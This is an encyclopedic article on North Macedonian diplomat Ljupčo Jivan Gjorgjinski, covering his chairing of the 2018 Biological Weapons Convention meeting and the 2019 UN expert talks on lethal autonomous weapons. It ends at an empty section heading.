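# Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski: North Macedonian diplomat and chair of UN talks on biological and autonomous weapons

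## Early career, and what a chair does at a Geneva disarmament meeting

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski (in Macedonian, Љупчо Јиван Ѓорѓински) is a North Macedonian diplomat who chaired two sets of arms-control talks at the United Nations in Geneva. In 2018 he chaired the annual meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. In 2019, and again in September 2020, he chaired the UN's expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which could select and attack targets without further human action. By 2023 he was a guest speaker on science diplomacy at TWAS, a science academy in Trieste.

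### From internet policy to the foreign ministry

The fullest account of his early career is an undated Internet Governance Forum profile, *Gjorgjinski, Ljupco Jivan*, which describes him as a member of the forum's advisory group. It reads like a candidate's own biography, so its list of jobs deserves more trust than its praise.

The first job listed in his profile is adviser to President Boris Trajkovski on information-society issues, the term then used for policy questions raised by the internet. He joined the preparations for the first World Summit on the Information Society early, prepared the country's position, and accompanied Trajkovski to Geneva, where the UN held the summit in December 2003. Trajkovski died in a plane crash two months later. The field was new to the country, which adopted its first information technology strategy only in 2004, with support from Trajkovski and the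 UN Development Programme (UNDP), according to *UNDP marks 30 years in North Macedonia* by the national news agency, MIA.

Gjorgjinski then worked for DiploFoundation, a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, as a project manager and tutor in its internet governance programme. He travelled with its team to the second summit, in Tunis in November 2005, and to the first meeting of the Internet Governance Forum, in Athens a year later. At the Forum, which grew out of the Tunis summit, governments, companies, engineers and campaign groups meet as equals and take no binding decisions. At disarmament meetings, by contrast, outsiders may speak but only states decide, and most of the argument is about what those states will agree to have in writing.

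He next worked for UNDP in Skopje, where he managed the Blue Ribbon Report, a review of the country's economic policy by a commission of experts. Two of the commission's members were economists from the Polish research institute CASE. According to CASE's *Comprehensive Policy Support Program to Development Agenda of Macedonia*, UNDP formed the commission in the spring of 2005 at the government's request, as it had done in several other post-communist countries. That was before Gjorgjinski went to Tunis and Athens with DiploFoundation, so he either held both jobs for a while or took over the report after the commission had started. The profile credits the report with policies that became the "backbone of three successive Macedonian governments", but offers no evidence for this large claim.

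Two more planning documents followed: the National Development Plan, which set out public investment for 2007 to 2012, and a study of policies that would ease the country's path towards the European Union, beyond the laws every candidate must adopt. He rose to programme officer for decentralisation and good governance. His last UNDP post looks like the closest thing in his early record to practice for chairing, because he coordinated a programme that involved three UN agencies, three ministries, a dozen municipalities, business associations and more than twenty non-governmental organisations.

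His public biographies omit his education and when and how he joined the foreign service. The UNDP work puts his arrival at the ministry after 2006, and he was there by 2014, when he joined the Internet Governance Forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, the committee that plans the Forum's yearly meeting. (The year is inferred from a later list, which has him in his third one-year term in 2016.) The Forum's records differ on his exact post in Skopje. The Forum first listed him as assistant director in the foreign minister's cabinet. *IGF 2015 Multistakeholder Advisory Group* lists him as senior adviser in the directorate for multilateral affairs, which deals with the UN and similar bodies. The 2016 list repeats the first entry word for word, so somebody may have copied it forward.

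By the autumn of 2016 he was running his country's mission in Geneva. The earliest trace of the posting is the UNHCR's *Provisional list of participants* for a meeting of the UN refugee agency, in an archive copy dated 2 October 2016. He continued to work on internet policy in Geneva. In February 2017 the mission held a briefing on digital policy in south-eastern Europe with the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss government initiative that DiploFoundation operates. According to Digital Watch's *Report for briefing for heads of missions* (2017), Gjorgjinski told the other diplomats that the Forum's coming meeting in Geneva was a great opportunity for small countries to express their interests. He also wanted parliaments to take up digital questions, since otherwise the courts would be under pressure to do so. Artificial intelligence came up only at the end, in an exchange about robotics and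 jobs.

### "Ambassador", and the two names of the country

Some reports call him "Ambassador Gjorgjinski", but his rank was Minister Counsellor, usually the grade of an embassy's second-in-command. He served as chargé d'affaires ad interim, the diplomat who runs a mission while it has no ambassador in place. UN Geneva's directory of diplomats in the city, *Missions permanentes auprès des Nations Unies à Genève* (2017), names no ambassador for his country. It lists only three diplomats at the mission: Gjorgjinski, one counsellor and one second secretary. Russia's names fill five pages. The United States also had a chargé in the same edition, so a vacant ambassador's post did not mean that a state was small or neglectful.

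A chargé stands in for an ambassador and tends to receive the same courtesies, which explains the confusion. UN Geneva's *CCW / LAWS Press conference*, the notice for a March 2019 briefing, puts an ambassador's "H.E." directly before his title of Minister Counsellor. *Forum Closing*, an investment forum page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives his title as chargé but lists him under "Ambassadors". A later biography, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Ljupčo Gjorgjinski*, accurately describes him as "acting head of mission".

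His country changed its name between his two chairmanships. Greece, which has a region called Macedonia, had long objected to a neighbouring state of that name, so the country joined the UN in 1993 under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At home, and in some of the lists above, it was the Republic of Macedonia. The two governments settled the dispute in the Prespa Agreement of June 2018, and the country became North Macedonia when the agreement took effect in February 2019. The UN Human Rights Council's *Draft report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2019), dated 7 February, still has the provisional name; the notice for the March press conference has the new one. The BWC papers of 2018 and the LAWS papers of 2019 therefore give different country names for the same chair and mission, the provisional name in 2018 and North Macedonia in 2019.

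### The two treaties

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, or states parties, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the weapons and equipment to deliver them. Whether a laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen therefore depends on its purpose, so keeping one to make a vaccine is allowed but keeping it for a weapons programme is a breach. Purpose is difficult to inspect, and the treaty set up no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Instead, members hold a Review Conference, normally every five years, to examine how the treaty is working and set the work to follow, and smaller annual meetings to carry that work on. In 2018 the BWC had about 180 members and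 a support unit of three people.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains mostly procedure. Its prohibitions are in five separate protocols, which each state can accept or decline, though it must accept at least two to join. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars. Members can add a protocol when a new weapon emerges, as they did for blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Those who want rules on autonomous weapons often cite that precedent.

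The CCW's members (called High Contracting Parties, about 125 in 2019) took up autonomous weapons in the same framework. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces the present talks to the 2016 Review Conference, which created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that first met in November 2017. The group is "open-ended", which in UN usage means that every member may attend, and despite the group's name, most of the people in the room are diplomats. Other states and organisations can attend as observers.

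### Consensus

Both bodies work by consensus, adopting a text without a vote and only if no participating state objects. On the last day the chair usually takes the meeting through the draft report paragraph by paragraph, asks whether anyone wishes to speak, and brings down the gavel if nobody does, since silence counts as acceptance. A government that dislikes a sentence can let it pass and then explain its reading in a statement, so a text can be adopted by consensus even if few governments are enthusiastic about it.

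The argument for the consensus rule is that a weapons ban achieves little without the states that might build the weapon, and those states would leave a forum that could outvote them. The drawback is that one delegation can block what all the others want. The threat of an objection also affects the text long before anyone objects, because drafters remove words that a likely objector would reject or replace them with words that each side can interpret in its own way. Few states like to object alone in front of the whole room, so much of a chair's work is finding out in private who would really object and who is only bargaining.

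### How a small mission gets the chair

Geneva's disarmament treaties still choose chairs through three regional groups that date from the Cold War: a Western group, an Eastern European group, and a much larger group of non-aligned and other states. In the BWC, the groups take turns nominating the chair of the annual meeting, which approves the nomination, and the other two groups supply vice-chairs. The CCW's annual meeting also chooses who will lead the expert group the following year. The 2018 meeting chose Gjorgjinski for 2019, according to UNODA. Members of the Conference on Disarmament, which also negotiates in Geneva, instead take turns presiding for four weeks each, according to the Albanian government's account of Geneva diplomacy.

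Rotating the chair by group favours small Eastern European states. Their group has about two dozen members and the non-aligned group has more than a hundred, yet each chairs the BWC equally often. The same few missions also share the group's other work. Bosnia and Herzegovina coordinated the group in early 2017, according to Digital Watch. A Bulgarian ambassador, Yuri Sterk, chaired the CCW's annual meeting in 2024, according to the Bulgarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland, Geneva, Permanent Representation of the Republic of Bulgaria* (2024).

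Some governments also don't want the job. A chair has to stay neutral, and a government with a large weapons industry or a strong position on a ban would usually rather be free to argue its own case. A country with little at stake gives up less by staying neutral and arouses less suspicion. Groups choose their chairs in private, so the reasons for choosing Gjorgjinski are partly guesswork. He was head of his mission in all but title, and he had spent more than a decade in and around UN meetings, which probably helped.

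The workload is heavy for a mission of three diplomats. The Geneva branch of the UN secretariat's disarmament office supports the treaty meetings, according to UN Geneva. In practice, it provides documents, interpretation, procedural advice and much of the drafting, while the chair handles the politics.

### What a chair can do, and where it stops

A chair's influence begins with the programme of work, the timetable that divides the available hours among subjects. The CCW's members gave the LAWS group seven days in 2019, five in March and two in August. At the usual two three-hour sessions a day, that comes to 42 hours, or about twenty minutes for each member state if all of them spoke. A subject that gets half a day may earn a paragraph in the report, but there is very little chance of that for a subject without its own slot.

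Before the meeting, the chair may send out guiding questions, which do a good deal to steer the debate. A question such as "Is a new treaty needed?" encourages delegations to restate positions that everyone has known for years. Asking which stages in a weapon's life call for human control, and of what kind, may produce overlapping answers that the chair can use in drafting a text.

The chair's next tool is the non-paper, an informal draft with no official standing. Because nobody has to defend it, a chair can circulate a possible wording, see who objects, and withdraw it without any delegation having lost the point. The chair can also test ideas orally in informal consultations with single delegations, with groups, or with the six or seven states whose objections matter most. If talks stall on one subject, the chair can ask another diplomat to act as facilitator and look for agreement on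 that subject alone. Much of the real negotiation happens in these settings, which leave no public record, so it is hard to say afterwards how much of a result was the chair's doing.

The chair loses this freedom once delegations turn to the draft report, because any state can object to a paragraph, a word or the whole document. The chair can propose new language, suspend the meeting, keep delegations in the room past midnight or appeal to their sense of responsibility, but cannot overrule them. The expert group on LAWS sends its agreed report to the CCW's annual meeting, which decides whether to endorse it. The report does not become law, because a binding rule would require a new protocol, which would bind only the states that ratify it.

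A chair may issue a summary of the discussion on the chair's own authority, and no state can veto it. The summary can include ideas that the meeting would not have adopted, such as a proposal that most delegations supported and two or three refused. Some states insist on a sentence noting that they have not agreed to the summary, and a delegation that later quotes it as the view of the meeting can expect another delegation to correct it.

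## Chairing the Biological Weapons Convention meeting of 2018

On 1 February 2018, the BWC's members confirmed Gjorgjinski as chair of their annual meeting, according to UNODA's *News from 2018* (2018). The meeting took place on 4–7 December. Its main task was to turn the work of five Meetings of Experts, held in August, into results that every member could accept. It also had to deal with the treaty's finances, which took up most of the week.

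Members had designed this arrangement a year earlier. They set aside twelve days a year from 2018 to 2020, eight for the experts and four for the December meeting, according to the meeting's official report, the United Nations' *Rapport de la Réunion des États parties de 2018* (2018). One diplomat used to chair both the expert and December meetings, as Richard Guthrie notes in *The 2018 Meeting of States Parties* (2018), his daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project. Under the new arrangement, each Meeting of Experts had its own chair. This spread the work, but Gjorgjinski had to assemble one text from five discussions he had not led.

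### What the experts had produced

The meeting on assistance probably offered the best chance of a result. Article VII of the treaty obliges members to help a country endangered by a breach, but no framework exists for handling requests for help. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*, an account in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the meeting's chair, Daniel Nord of Sweden, found widespread support for creating one. Delegations disagreed about how and when to do so. Nord suggested testing draft forms and guidelines in exercises before members formally adopted them.

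Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil, who chaired the meeting on science and technology, identified biological risk assessment and a voluntary code of conduct for scientists as two subjects members might agree on by 2021. Maria Teresa Almojuela of the Philippines proposed an action plan on peaceful cooperation and an officer dedicated to it in the treaty's support unit. Julio Herráiz of Spain, who was responsible for national implementation, wanted more work on the yearly declarations about biological activities, which members are supposed to file but only about 40% did.

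At the meeting on strengthening the treaty as an institution, some members still wanted a new binding agreement and others still refused one, the same dispute that had defeated the verification protocol in 2001. The meeting's Czech chair, Otakar Gorgol, saw no prospect of consensus "now or in the near future" and recommended smaller political steps that would not prejudice either position.

All of this came from the five chairs on their own authority. Gjorgjinski asked each of them for a paper on what the December report might include, so he had enough material.

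### The letters about money

The BWC is funded entirely by its members' dues. The UN used to commit money in the expectation that states would pay later in the year. Now it had to have the cash in hand before it booked a meeting or signed a staff contract, as Mackby (2019) explained in *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*, in the magazine Arms Control Today. Late payments, previously a nuisance, could now cancel a meeting.

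Gjorgjinski wrote to all members on 6 August, the day before the experts first met, asking for proposals to make the finances predictable. That month Guthrie warned, in BWPP (2018), that the money available would not pay for four days in December. On 26 September Gjorgjinski passed on the same news from UNODA. On 8 November he told members that the meeting would have three formal days, not four, and that Thursday 6 December would be used for informal talks without interpreters.

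He also wrote an information paper on the causes of the shortage and possible remedies, which the 2017 meeting and, in November 2018, a committee of the UN General Assembly had requested. A shorter paper accompanied it, setting out "elements" of a possible decision for delegations to debate before anyone drafted the report.

### Tuesday and Wednesday morning: no vice-chairs

Delegations from 116 states parties took part. On Tuesday, Gjorgjinski first gave the floor to Russia, which complained that the Swiss authorities had stopped and searched two of its diplomats at Geneva airport. If it happened again, Russia would block decisions, stop its payments and call for the meeting to move to another country, according to *2018 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties* (2018), an assessment by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the women's peace organisation WILPF.

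He then proposed an agenda with an extra item, "Organisation of the work of the Meeting". The reason became clear when Indonesia asked on a point of order why the meeting did not have its usual two vice-chairs. No rule set out how to appoint them. In practice, each of the two regional groups not holding the chair nominated someone, who was appointed unless anyone objected. In 2018 nobody objected to the French diplomat nominated by the Western group, but the United States objected to the non-aligned group's Venezuelan nominee.

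Gjorgjinski announced consultations for Tuesday evening and brought the matter back to the full meeting on Wednesday. The United States cited Venezuela's domestic political situation and its unpaid dues. Several delegations replied that quarrels between two countries had no place in the BWC's procedures. The argument about dues was also a little selective, since Brazil owed more than Venezuela and Dalcero had still become chair of the science meeting in August. The politics probably mattered more than the debt.

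The members decided to have no vice-chairs that year. They recorded that this set no precedent and that they would return to the question of appointments. The meeting could then proceed without anyone having conceded the principle, but Gjorgjinski had lost part of a short week.

### Wednesday afternoon: budgeting for 90%

Delegates spent the afternoon on finance. Two UN managers came to answer questions, and the discussion separated two problems that delegations tended to confuse. Some states paid late in the year, which left too little cash in the early months. Others did not pay at all, and their debts accumulated. Arrears, some of them several years old, stood at about $236,000, a tiny sum for governments, but the treaty's budget was also small. Mackby lists the five largest debtors, in order, as Brazil, Venezuela, Nigeria, Libya and Argentina, and together they owed more than three quarters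 of the total. Guthrie estimates that Brazil alone owed roughly half.

On average, members only ever paid 90% of each year's dues. Suppose, for illustration, that they approve a $1 million programme. If $900,000 arrives and the UN spends the full million, the treaty is $100,000 short, and the same shortfall is added the next year. Gjorgjinski suggested a "firm budget" that would assume from the start that only 90% would arrive, and fit the meetings and staff to that amount. The debt would then stop growing, and the UN could commit the money with more confidence.

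Some delegations liked the idea, but others pointed out that a state that paid in full would get only 90% of what it had paid for. The alternative, charging reliable payers more to fill the gap, would be worse for them and would reward the states that had not paid. The firm budget limited the damage from unpaid bills, but it gave debtors no reason to pay.

Delegations also discussed a reserve to cover months when money was short. Voluntary contributions could start one quickly. Using members' regular dues would make it their common property, but reaching agreement on that in the same week was impossible.

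### Thursday: a smaller room

On Thursday the meeting moved to a room normally used for side events. The lack of interpretation put some delegates at a disadvantage, and several cited it in the corridors as proof that the finances needed fixing. BWPP reported, though, that the smaller room made the discussion livelier.

Gjorgjinski brought a second version of his elements paper, shorter and more tightly worded. He repeated that states paying in full should not subsidise the rest. He also told delegates that UN officials needed to know clearly what the members wanted, and offered to work out how to tell them.

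The chairs of the expert meetings took up most of the day. Guthrie noted firm agreement on some points about assistance and deep divisions over institutional strengthening. Agreement on a few modest sentences about assistance must have seemed possible that evening.

### Friday: the last night

Gjorgjinski introduced a draft report on Friday morning with a section on finance. Brazil disliked the phrases "discourage non-payment" and "repayment plans", and said that "repayment plans" did not seem to appear in treaties without penalties for non-payment. It strongly opposed penalties. At one point, Gjorgjinski left the podium to shake hands with delegates from the treaty's new members. Palestine, Niue and the Central African Republic had joined during the year. The United States welcomed only Niue and the Central African Republic by name.

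He circulated another draft over lunch, and the delegates negotiated through the afternoon and evening. When the normal UN working day ended, they moved to the Council Chamber, their fourth room in four days and the one where negotiators had worked out the BWC.

Brazil wanted to delete the statement that Thursday had been informal "due to budgetary constraints". Many delegations replied that the reason was not in doubt, since the chair had given it in his own letter. The final text attributes the informal day to the financial environment, a vaguer explanation. Another draft sentence called payment "of utmost importance and prerequisite for the sustainability of the BWC". Venezuela and Brazil objected to "prerequisite", arguing that payment was one obligation among many, and Germany said the discussion was becoming "absurd". "Prerequisite" was removed, but "utmost importance" stayed. Most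 of the countries that opposed the sentence were in arrears, according to BWPP.

Iran would not accept substantive text on the experts' work, and Guthrie holds its delegation responsible for the lack of any. Guthrie also describes the visible frustration of China and Russia, which often sided with Iran elsewhere. Russia had backed Iran and Syria against most Western states at a chemical weapons conference only a week earlier, but here it pressed hard for a result and had a joint paper with Britain on assistance under Article VII. Mackby adds that Venezuela and a few others supported Iran. Guthrie wrote that Iran's position "defies any conventional political analysis", and neither writer gives Iran's own reasons.

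The report reduced five meetings and eight days of discussion mainly to one sentence, which begins "No consensus was reached on the deliberations including any possible outcomes". The members adopted it at 00.24 on Saturday, though the report gives the date as 7 December. Gjorgjinski said he regretted that it could not include more substance, and particularly regretted losing the reference to the experts' chairs, who in his view had done excellent work. The meeting closed eleven minutes later.

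### Who was to blame for the missing substance

Reaching Critical Will blamed a handful of states that treat consensus as absolute unanimity. Lentzos criticized the practice itself more strongly, arguing that it produces watered-down texts and had slowed the treaty's development almost to a standstill. She proposed a report that would list the recommendations members agreed on and acknowledge those that had failed. Iran could presumably have blocked that report too. A chair's summary would have avoided the problem, but the official list of documents has none from Gjorgjinski on the meeting as a whole. The list does include the five chairs' non-binding papers, which record the experts' proposals.

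The outcome is hard to blame on the chairing. Yann Hwang, the French ambassador for disarmament, chaired the December 2019 meeting with two vice-chairs and four formal days, and the members adopted the same "no consensus" sentence, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019). They did name and thank the chairs of the experts' meetings, as Gjorgjinski had wanted. CBW Events (2025) reported that the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 had no substantive discussion.

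### The Working Capital Fund

The chair's months of preparation did produce a financial measure, the Working Capital Fund, which members created to lend the treaty money until expected dues arrive. For example, a government whose budget year begins in July might always pay in August. Under the UN's cash rule, nobody could sign a contract in January that relied on that payment. The fund can advance the money in January, and the treaty repays it from members' dues within twelve months. Contracts for the support unit's staff have priority.

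The fund cannot cover dues that a government never pays, because no money would come in to repay the loan. The members therefore allowed it to lend only against dues they could reasonably expect, judging by the amount and timing of payments over the previous three years. They financed it through voluntary contributions and left the next Review Conference to decide whether to use regular dues. Guthrie expected the contributions to come from governments that already paid their dues reliably.

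The members also adopted a version of Gjorgjinski's firm budget. They replaced his fixed 90% with a limit on each year's spending commitments equal to the average share of dues collected over the previous three years, unless payments showed that more was coming. They asked debtors to pay as soon as possible and the chair to find out why they had not, but imposed no penalty.

He kept his Thursday promise in a letter of 31 January 2019 explaining to UN officials what the members had meant by these measures. The UN announced the fund's formal establishment on 7 May, according to UNODA's *News from 2019* (2019). By late November it held roughly $275,000 (BWPP, 2019), more than the total arrears a year earlier. Mackby had warned that the accumulated deficit might force cuts in 2019, but all eight days of expert meetings and all four days in December went ahead.

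Members credited the 2018 measures, including the fund, with improving the finances. It is hard to tell how much the fund contributed, because the spending limit was introduced alongside it. By 31 August 2021 the fund had grown to about $630,000, and Guthrie wrote in BWPP's *The 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021) that it had made meetings easier to plan. Considerable arrears remained, some many years old.

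## Chairing the autonomous weapons talks of 2019

At their annual meeting of 21–23 November 2018, the CCW's members chose Gjorgjinski to chair their expert group on LAWS, less than two weeks before he opened the BWC meeting. The appointment was for 2019 only. The group had met for ten days in 2018, but Russia insisted on cutting that to seven in 2019, according to SIPRI.

He inherited ten "possible guiding principles" that the group had agreed on in 2018, listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). They covered points that delegations had found they could all accept since the CCW first discussed the subject in 2014, for example that IHL applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. The word "possible" meant that no delegation had committed to them yet.

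The mandate gave him little direction. The 2016 Review Conference had asked the group to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", a phrase vague enough to suit both governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new rules.

### Questions instead of speeches

Gjorgjinski left out the general debate that opens many UN meetings, in which delegations read out prepared statements. He explained in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that delegations had asked him early in the year for a discussion aimed at an outcome. He kept the agenda items of earlier years and added one on the challenges that lethal autonomous weapons systems might pose to international humanitarian law. He took the idea from the opening paragraph of the 2018 principles, where every state had already accepted that such challenges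 might exist, so the item was hard to refuse.

He also put written questions to delegations under the agenda items, and these caused an argument on the first morning, 25 March. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), one proposal was to delete the questions to save discussion time and to shorten the session on the human role in using force. Other delegations defended both. Someone then suggested a footnote saying that the questions were only indicative and needed no consensus. One delegation rejected this and wanted the questions in a separate paper. The questions ended up as an annex to the group's report.

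The questions were practical. One was how far humans are involved in using weapons already in service that can select or engage targets themselves. Examples included air defences, loitering weapons (which circle an area until they find a target), mines and "sentry" guns. A delegation could answer from its own army's experience without first taking a position on a treaty.

Another question was whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to its separate functions. Delegations that answered said a weapon could be autonomous in one function, such as navigation, but not in another, such as choosing a target. This distinction was useful because a drone that steers itself raises far fewer legal problems than one that selects its own targets. Delegations largely agreed to concentrate on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, known in the talks as the "critical functions".

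On Thursday and Friday the group worked informally through summary documents on each subject. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, told Gjorgjinski that draft text had helped to focus the discussion, but that it was a shame the drafts only summarised the sessions (Wareham, 2019, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*). According to ICT4Peace, a Swiss-based foundation, the week's only concrete result was that the "possible guiding principles" became "guiding principles". It also noticed that African delegations, which were often small, were largely absent from the debate, perhaps because a UN group on weapons in space was meeting at the same time.

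### Three extra days

Gjorgjinski used the nearly five months between the two formal sessions for drafting. He sent an invitation to informal talks on 7 May and a first non-paper on 19 May. New drafts followed on 19 June and on 9, 19 and 21 August, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. He also convened a day of informal talks in May, another on 28 June and a third on 13 August, which brought the year's total back to ten days, as in 2018.

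In the May non-paper he arranged the draft conclusions as sub-points under the existing principles. In June he proposed turning some of these points into new principles, which is probably how the list gained an eleventh. Presenting the same material both ways let him test whether states would more readily accept an idea as a comment on an agreed principle or as a separate commitment.

The June draft also proposed two more years of talks to "work towards developing a framework" and mentioned a "normative instrument". More than fifty states came to discuss it, according to Wareham (2019) in *Intervention by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. She thanked Gjorgjinski for trying to bring positions together but attacked the draft as weak. It did not call for a legally binding instrument, although many states had asked for one, and she could not see what a "normative instrument" would be in practice.

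France complained instead that the informal days were outside the official agenda and had no interpretation, so delegations had unequal chances to attend and could not always speak in their preferred language. It was a fair point, and Gjorgjinski had heard it before, at the BWC's informal Thursday. But the group could hardly have negotiated its long draft in the two days left in August.

### The eleven principles

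The group affirmed the ten principles without the word "possible" and added one, principle (c). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the full list in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

Several principles restate existing law. IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including any LAWS (a). A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances (e). Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains a similar duty, so diplomats call these checks "Article 36 reviews". States should also consider how the new technology could help them comply with the law (h). This point suited the United States and Russia, which argued that autonomous weapons could strike more precisely.

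Others concern people and safety. States must ensure accountability for new weapons, partly by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control (d). They should guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation (f), and assess and reduce risks from design through to deployment (g). The last three principles concern the debate itself. Diplomats should not describe the technology as if it were human (i) or hamper its peaceful uses (j), and the CCW is an appropriate place to deal with it (k).

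Principle (b), morally the most important, keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". An officer therefore could not blame the software for an unlawful strike. Responsibility is different from control, though. If a commander launches a weapon that searches an area for two hours and then picks its own target, the commander is responsible for the result under (b), but the principle does not require anyone to approve the target or be able to call the weapon back.

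Under principle (b), states should also consider human responsibility across the weapon's "entire life cycle". A government can use that phrase to argue that its designers and testers provided part of the human involvement long before the attack. During the year's discussions, some participants held that human judgement must be exercised close to the time of the attack to be meaningful, and the principle does not settle that dispute.

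The new principle (c) comes a little closer to the idea of human control. Under it, "human–machine interaction" should ensure that any use of a weapon complies with international law, and may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on factors including the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. Under this approach, a ship's defensive gun might need little supervision when firing at missiles over open sea but a great deal beside a busy harbour.

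Principle (c) sets no minimum level of human involvement. It lists factors to consider but gives no way to weigh them, and it uses "should" where (b) uses "must". A government that thinks IHL requires little human involvement can accept the principle as easily as one that thinks it requires a person behind every shot. Still, the list of principles did not mention human–machine interaction before 2019, and the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the addition (ICRC 2019).

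The opening paragraph also safeguards cautious governments, because the group affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Maya Brehm of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and is named after the same treaty provision, doubted that the principles would influence weapons development. In *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, she pointed out that they do not commit anyone to particular behaviour.

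### August: a meeting until 03.08

The second session opened on Tuesday 20 August and ended at 3:08 on Thursday morning. Russia wanted changes in every paragraph of the draft conclusions and recommendations, so the text was displayed on a screen with the edits marked. The best account is Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (2019), written for Reaching Critical Will. It is openly partisan, since that organisation is a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

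Late at night Russia insisted repeatedly that autonomy was not a key characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons. Acheson called this "rather surreal", and it frustrated other delegations, but it followed from Russia's interests. Many weapons already in service have some autonomy, so a future rule might cover them if autonomy defined the category. Russia had argued in 2018 that the group should look at future systems with advanced artificial intelligence rather than existing ones.

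The dispute over "human control" mattered more. Most states used the phrase, and the group's earlier reports had contained it. The United States objected that people interpreted "control" in different, even contradictory, ways. It preferred "human judgement", the term in a Pentagon directive that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could meet that standard without anyone supervising it after launch, if a commander had judged the situation well enough beforehand.

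On Tuesday the draft recommendations still referred to human control, which the Campaign welcomed, but by Thursday morning the reference was gone. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute the removal of the stand-alone phrase to US insistence. Acheson also names France, Russia and the United Kingdom as vocal opponents, although France's armed forces minister had used the phrase approvingly that year. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore it and failed.

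The word "control" remained in longer expressions, such as "human command and control" in principle (d) and "elements of control and judgement" in the conclusions. Before the meeting closed, the US delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future. Several delegations replied that they would expect that discussion in 2020.

Acheson also criticised the chairing. When Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on gender and racial bias in algorithms had been removed when nobody had objected to it, they got no real answer, while Russia's edits received everyone's attention. Gjorgjinski defended keeping weapons reviews in the text because they had broad support, but human control also had broad support, and that phrase was left out. He presumably judged that the United States would not give way on it, though this explains the removal of the passage on bias less well.

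Gjorgjinski avoided a repeat of the BWC meeting, which had ended without a substantive result. The conclusions in the LAWS report alternate between paragraphs whose wording everyone accepted and paragraphs listing points that needed more work. States could therefore adopt a substantive report without claiming to agree on everything.

### "Development"

The other August dispute was over a single word in the group's next mandate. By then the options ranged from a treaty, with a moratorium in the meantime, to no new measures. France and Germany wanted a declaration that would bind governments politically but not legally. Argentina and others favoured better weapons reviews. Portugal proposed a compilation of existing law and good practice, modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies.

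Gjorgjinski used the phrase "aspects of the normative and operational framework" to cover all of them. Roughly, the normative part would concern what is acceptable, and the operational part how armed forces stay within those limits. Everyone could accept that the group should clarify and consider such aspects, but Gjorgjinski and many states also wanted the group to develop them.

A group that clarifies can finish by describing existing rules, while a group that develops is expected to produce something new. Russia argued that only the 2021 Review Conference, not the experts themselves, could change the group's mandate. The delegations left this question and the number of meeting days for the next two years to the CCW's annual meeting in November.

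### What he proposed in his own name

On 8 November, five days before that meeting, the UN issued Gjorgjinski's summary. He wrote it "from the Chair's point of view" and restored some of what the August report had lost. He recorded that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary to comply with the law. He also included, in almost the same words, the passage on gender and racial bias whose absence Ireland and South Africa had regretted.

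In paragraph 40 he moved from reporting to making proposals. He strongly encouraged states to accept "development", calling the formula "a hard-won space for consensus among many policy options". He suggested that the normative part of the framework could set boundaries on the acceptable types and degrees of autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, taking account of the circumstances and starting from the human role in the use of force. The operational part could collect best practices for designing, deploying and using weapons that stayed within those boundaries.

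He left open whether to draw the boundaries through "exceptions or prohibitions". An earlier passage of the United Nations summary explains the choice. States could require direct human control as the rule and list exceptions, perhaps for defences against incoming missiles. Alternatively, they could set a more general standard, such as "meaningful" human control, and prohibit specific things, perhaps weapons that choose people as targets. (The missile and targeting examples are illustrations and do not come from his text.) The burden would fall on whoever wants an exception under the first approach and on whoever wants a ban under the second.

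Gjorgjinski's proposal went further than the group had. Its members broadly agreed by then that autonomy in weapons had to be limited, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, but they still disagreed about how much human control to require and whether to adopt new rules. Gjorgjinski hedged the proposal with "may" and "if possible", and he did not say whether the result should be binding. But a government that wanted a treaty could have used the proposal as an outline.

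His timetable gave two-fifths of the two years' meeting days to legal, technological and military questions in 2020, and three-fifths to the framework in 2021, with the final fifth only for negotiation. Almost all states wanted 30 days in total, which would have meant 12 days in 2020 and 18 in 2021, with the last six for negotiation.

### The November decision

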